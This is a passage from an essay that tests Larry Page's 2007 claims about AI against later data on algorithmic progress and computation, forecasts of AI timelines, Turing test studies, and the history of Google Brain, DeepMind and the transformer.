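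Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted formulas to over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Growth in computation still contributed more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the totals at roughly a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and a ten-million-fold increase in computation. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, computation accounts for about 60 percent of the combined gain.

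Estimates of this kind are indirect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in computation doesn't explain, just as economists do with productivity. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested the algorithms directly. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Everything they tested, including the change of basic design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 in total. Even with other people's estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total stayed below 100.

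Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The researchers trained two designs at a range of sizes: the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, the leading design before it. The transformer's advantage grew as the models did, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, the trend gives this breakdown:

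| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The figure of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the figure considerably. The study also stops at 2023, before models that reason at length, and leaves out most of the effect of better data. Omitting data matters for Page's claim too, because he set computation against algorithms and did not mention data separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts data as a third driver of progress alongside computation and algorithms.

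Other researchers take the dependence on scale seriously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but allows that the gain could be much larger with more computation and leaves the measurement to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computation. With 100 units of computation, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but any further improvement has no effect without more computation. The paper also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, and that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they had more and more computation to use.

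### Whether the transformer counts against Page

An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer compares all the words in a passage directly, so it doesn't have to compress the earlier ones into a summary, and chips can process the whole passage in parallel during training. This is the kind of invention people work out on a whiteboard. If the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured algorithmic gain, Page's forecast of "not so much" clever algorithms seems to understate their importance.

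In 2007, a reader of Gorelik's blog objected that if computing power mattered that much, the supercomputers of the day should have been much more intelligent. The objection was stronger than it looked. BlueGene/L, then the fastest supercomputer, performed about 280 trillion operations a second. In a year and a half, it could have done the 1.3 × 10^22 operations that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of a notable model in 2023. At least on paper, the hardware for such a model existed when Page gave his lecture, but nobody knew what to run on it or would have lent a supercomputer for eighteen months to find out.

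However, the transformer is short and fairly simple, and its advantage over the LSTM is modest without a great deal of computation. The computation used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, losing the whole 3,360-fold gain from algorithms would have set the field back a little under six years. If researchers had kept all the new algorithms but stayed at small scale, they would have gained less than a factor of 100, equivalent to about three years' growth in computation, and missed the ten-million-fold increase, which took more than eleven years.

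So the transformer counts against the second half of Page's sentence more than the first. He was right that AI would take "a lot of computation" and that the program would be short. Although he had made his fortune from a short program, he underestimated how much would depend on finding the right one.

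## "Not as far off as people think": the timing, and who built it

According to Bowery's transcript, Page ended the AI passage of the 2007 lecture by saying that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" and that AI was not as far off as people thought. He didn't name the people or give a year. We can judge his claim about timing only by finding out what other people expected.

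### What people expected

The longest estimate came from inside Google. Craig Silverstein, the company's first employee and its technology director, was 31 when CNET interviewed him in May 2004, according to MediaPost's *Google's Man Behind the Curtain* (2004). He wanted a search engine as smart as a reference librarian, one that would understand ordinary language and know as much as the librarian about the world and the person asking. He said his usual answer for how long that would take was 200 to 300 years, and probably nearer 300. Researchers in the 1960s had expected to solve these problems by 2004, he said, but the field was hardly any closer. The linguist Mark Liberman reprinted the exchange on Language Log, applied a programmers' rule of thumb for deadlines (double the number and move up to the next unit of time), and got four to six thousand years.

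Silverstein was partly joking too, since he added that he would not be around for anyone to contradict him. But he gave this answer regularly, and the librarian he imagined is almost exactly the machine Page had been describing since 2000, so his estimate is the closest match to Page's claim.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, offered a much earlier date, also as a joke. He did so while introducing a talk that Goertzel gave at Google on 30 May 2007, and Goertzel reconstructed the introduction from memory in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*. In Norvig's story, Page had been hearing about "strong AI" and asked whether Google shouldn't be doing something about it. Norvig then entered "Human-level intelligence" in the company's planning spreadsheet for the year 2030, after writing scripts to extend the spreadsheet that far. Within an hour somebody had added a Macintosh version,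 due 90 days later. Goertzel took the date as half serious. It was 23 years away, and Müller and Bostrom (2016) observe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that such predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them.

For a wider sample there is a poll from AI@50, a conference that Dartmouth College held on 13–15 July 2006, according to Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*. It marked 50 years since the summer project at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field. The audience included every surviving participant from 1956, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. They voted with wireless handsets on the earliest date that machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The organizers did not publish the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom,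 who did:

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

So 100 of the 123 voters expected such machines after 2056 or not at all. But the poll was informal, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* passes on two cautions from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably students, and some may have thought the question covered consciousness. Answers to another question from the same day support the second caution. When asked how soon people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 21 percent of the 89 voters said never, and about half said within 50 years. Understanding how to build something is easier than building it, but the words "every other aspect" probably account for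 some of the pessimism.

The mood outside the conference was no more optimistic. In *It's a no-brainer*, Bradbury reported for The Independent that AI's developers "still have far to go" and asked why there were no robot butlers. Anyone who believed in 2007 that AI was closer than people thought was therefore disagreeing with most of the field, although Norvig's joke shows that expecting AI within a working lifetime was not absurd at Google.

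### Whether Page gave a date in 2006

Page's claim is harder to assess because he put no number on it, though by some accounts he had come close to doing so nine months earlier, at the Zeitgeist conference in London. According to *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, he said there that technology tends to change faster than expected and that AI could be a reality in just a few years. Futurismic's *Google Makes Big Promises* likewise reports him saying that AI for search "could be only a few years away". But the Memepunks summary in Rough Type says he refused to predict when Google would reach its goal.

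Neither account of "a few years" quotes Page directly, and the words from Channel 4's report that Battelle reproduced contain no date. The versions are also compatible, since Page could have declined to name a year and then added that technology sometimes moves quickly and AI could be only a few years off. That is probably roughly what happened, although it is an odd thing to say alongside an estimate that Google was 5 percent of the way there. As a firm forecast, "a few years" would have been wrong, since Google was still answering most queries with links in 2010, but it would be unfair to hold him to it on this evidence.

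### Three meanings of AI

Whether AI has arrived depends on the definition. No system fully meets Page's, because none returns exactly the right answer every time. But today's language models answer most questions people ask in ordinary language. Silverstein's librarian could do little more than that, except that it also knew the person asking. Silverstein's earliest date was 2204, so he was out by about 180 years.

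A stricter meaning is passing the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers play 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the machine half the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its games, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. They chose Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 56 percent. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators weren't just guessing. Interrogators chose it only 23 percent of the time.

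Those scores for GPT-4.5 and LLaMA depended on instructing the models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only in this way, scored 21 percent, slightly below ELIZA, though it could answer far more questions. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12 percent of games. They usually explained their verdicts by citing a witness's style or the flow of the conversation. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators judged a witness human because it didn't know something an AI would know. A machine that met Page's definition would therefore have to hide its abilities in order to pass.

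Later studies support the result but add little to its significance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in a small experiment with people from Tampere University's participant database. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger but easier game, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players facing a bot recognized it 60 percent of the time. Turing predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. The same paper notes that this prediction is often mistaken for his criterion for passing. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 in character were right 27 percent of the time. Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late, so he was far too optimistic about AI but still much closer than Silverstein.

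The strictest meaning is AI that matches people at all mental work, usually called human-level AI or AGI. AI already surpasses nearly everyone in some fields, including mathematics, but even the people who expect AGI soonest say it has not arrived. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it in two to three years.

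24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces Hassabis's AGI forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine and gives the year as 2028 or 2029. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. Very few people could do that, so in one respect his standard is higher than typical human ability.

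Hassabis works for a company that sells AI, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the company now describes AGI as close. The record of AI company leaders is a reason to discount such statements, but only somewhat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everybody had expected slower progress. Company leaders were the main exception, and what they promised in six months took six to 18. If Hassabis is too optimistic by the same factor of up to three, AGI would arrive by about 2035. This applies a pattern from short forecasts to a much longer one, but 2035 is still two decades before 2056. A survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 also supports a date before 2056. They asked AI researchers and theorists when a machine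 would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than all mental work. The median answer was an even chance by 2040.

| Meaning of AI | Position in December 2026 | Against Silverstein (2204 to 2304) | Against the AI@50 majority (after 2056, or never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers most questions put in ordinary language | Achieved | Page was right | No fair comparison, because the poll asked about much more |
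| Passes a Turing test | Achieved in 2025, in five-minute chats | Page was right | Page was right only if conversation covers every aspect of intelligence |
| Matches people at all mental work | Not achieved | Open, but Page was very probably right | Open, with later forecasts favoring Page |

Whether Page was right depends as much on who counts as "people" as on the choice of meaning. Six voters at AI@50 expected full machine intelligence by 2016, and AI was further off than they thought. The strictest version of his claim cannot yet be judged against Norvig's date of 2030. Page was right about the majority, which was the natural reading of his words, but the majority was so pessimistic that he could have been wrong about the date by decades and still been right that AI was closer than they thought.

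### Who was trying to build it in 2007

Goertzel already doubted that Google had a serious AGI effort when he went there to give his talk. He deliberately looked for evidence of one and found none. He thought a secret effort very unlikely, because dozens of scientists would have had to hide it convincingly. A friend who had applied for a job at Google said the interviewers cared more about his programming than his research. Goertzel ran Novamente, a small company trying to build AGI, and admitted that Google's lack of interest suited him, but this gave him no obvious reason to overlook a rival.

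Other signs pointed the opposite way. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Building Out Artificial Intelligence?* (2006) repeats the historian George Dyson's story that a Google employee told him the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI". A reader of Goertzel's post pointed to internal papers that listed having the world's top AI laboratory among Google's goals. Goertzel replied that in practice this meant narrow AI, programs for particular tasks. CNNMoney's *Imagining the Google Future* (2006) guessed that Google had a team for any long-term bet one could name, including AI and the space elevator. The guess shows how far off the magazine thought AI was, but it isn't evidence that Google had an AI team.

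Norvig's story, if it has any truth in it, counts against Page, because a founder who already had a strong AI project would not need to ask his research director whether the company should be doing something about it. Norvig's priorities also differed from Page's. A commenter on Slashdot praised Norvig's focus on keywords over natural language, which fits poorly with a company building a machine to answer any question.

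Much of the disagreement comes from how Page and Goertzel defined AI. Page counted better search as progress towards AI, so his statement was true in his own sense, because Google had engineers working on translation and query interpretation. Goertzel was looking for people working directly on general intelligence, and in that sense the statement was false, as far as anyone outside Google could tell.

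### Built, bought and overtaken

Goertzel predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, "they will buy it rather than build it", but Google built its first serious effort in-house. Google Brain began in 2011 in Google X, the division Brin ran, and the engineer Jeff Dean built it up. Dean had joined Google in 1999 and co-wrote the 2007 paper on translation with trillions of words, so at least one important contributor was already there when Page spoke. In 2012 the team used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network on ten million still images from YouTube, and part of the network learned to respond to cats without being told what a cat was. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin recalled responding "oh, okay, cool" when Dean reported that his system could tell cats from dogs.

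Then, in 2013, Google acquired a tiny company belonging to the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Ilya Sutskever. In January 2014, with Page as chief executive, it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 with the stated aim of building general intelligence. Legg had once worked for Goertzel. The DeepMind purchase was very close to what Goertzel had predicted, and it came within seven years.

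But Google itself produced the most important invention, the transformer. Its researchers published the design in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, so it came from Google but not from web search. OpenAI then used the design for its GPT models and in November 2022 released ChatGPT, the first such system to reach a mass audience.

Speaking at Stanford in December 2025, Brin said Google "messed up" in those years by not taking the transformer seriously enough and not investing enough in computation to scale it up. He said Google was also too scared to put chatbots in front of people because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI "ran with it", with help from former Google researchers such as Sutskever. Brin had reason to be modest in front of students, and the admission was easier to make because Google had recovered by then. Still, he was a founder criticizing his own company's record, and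 the order of events supports his account.

Page had said that AI would take a great deal of computation, and Google had more of it than almost anyone, with data centers and, from the mid-2010s, its own AI chips. Yet by Brin's account, Google failed to act on its own founder's prediction when it mattered most. Brin doesn't entirely share Page's view. He told a student that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computation over the past decade, the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues estimated. His only worked example came from physics, where better methods for calculating how bodies move under gravity had contributed more than faster computers.

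After ChatGPT came out, Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 under Hassabis, and the combined laboratory makes Gemini. Goertzel's prediction was about half right, because Google bought the laboratory's leader and much of its ambition but developed the transformer, the chips and Brain in-house. His reason for the prediction has held up less well. He thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem that a culture of great coding and lots of data would not solve. Language models owe a great deal to that culture, and they have come much closer to general intelligence than Novamente did.

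Google is now back at the forefront of AI, and over a billion people a month use its Gemini app. In his Stanford talk, Brin credited the recovery to Google's neural network research, its data centers and its own chips, all begun long before ChatGPT.
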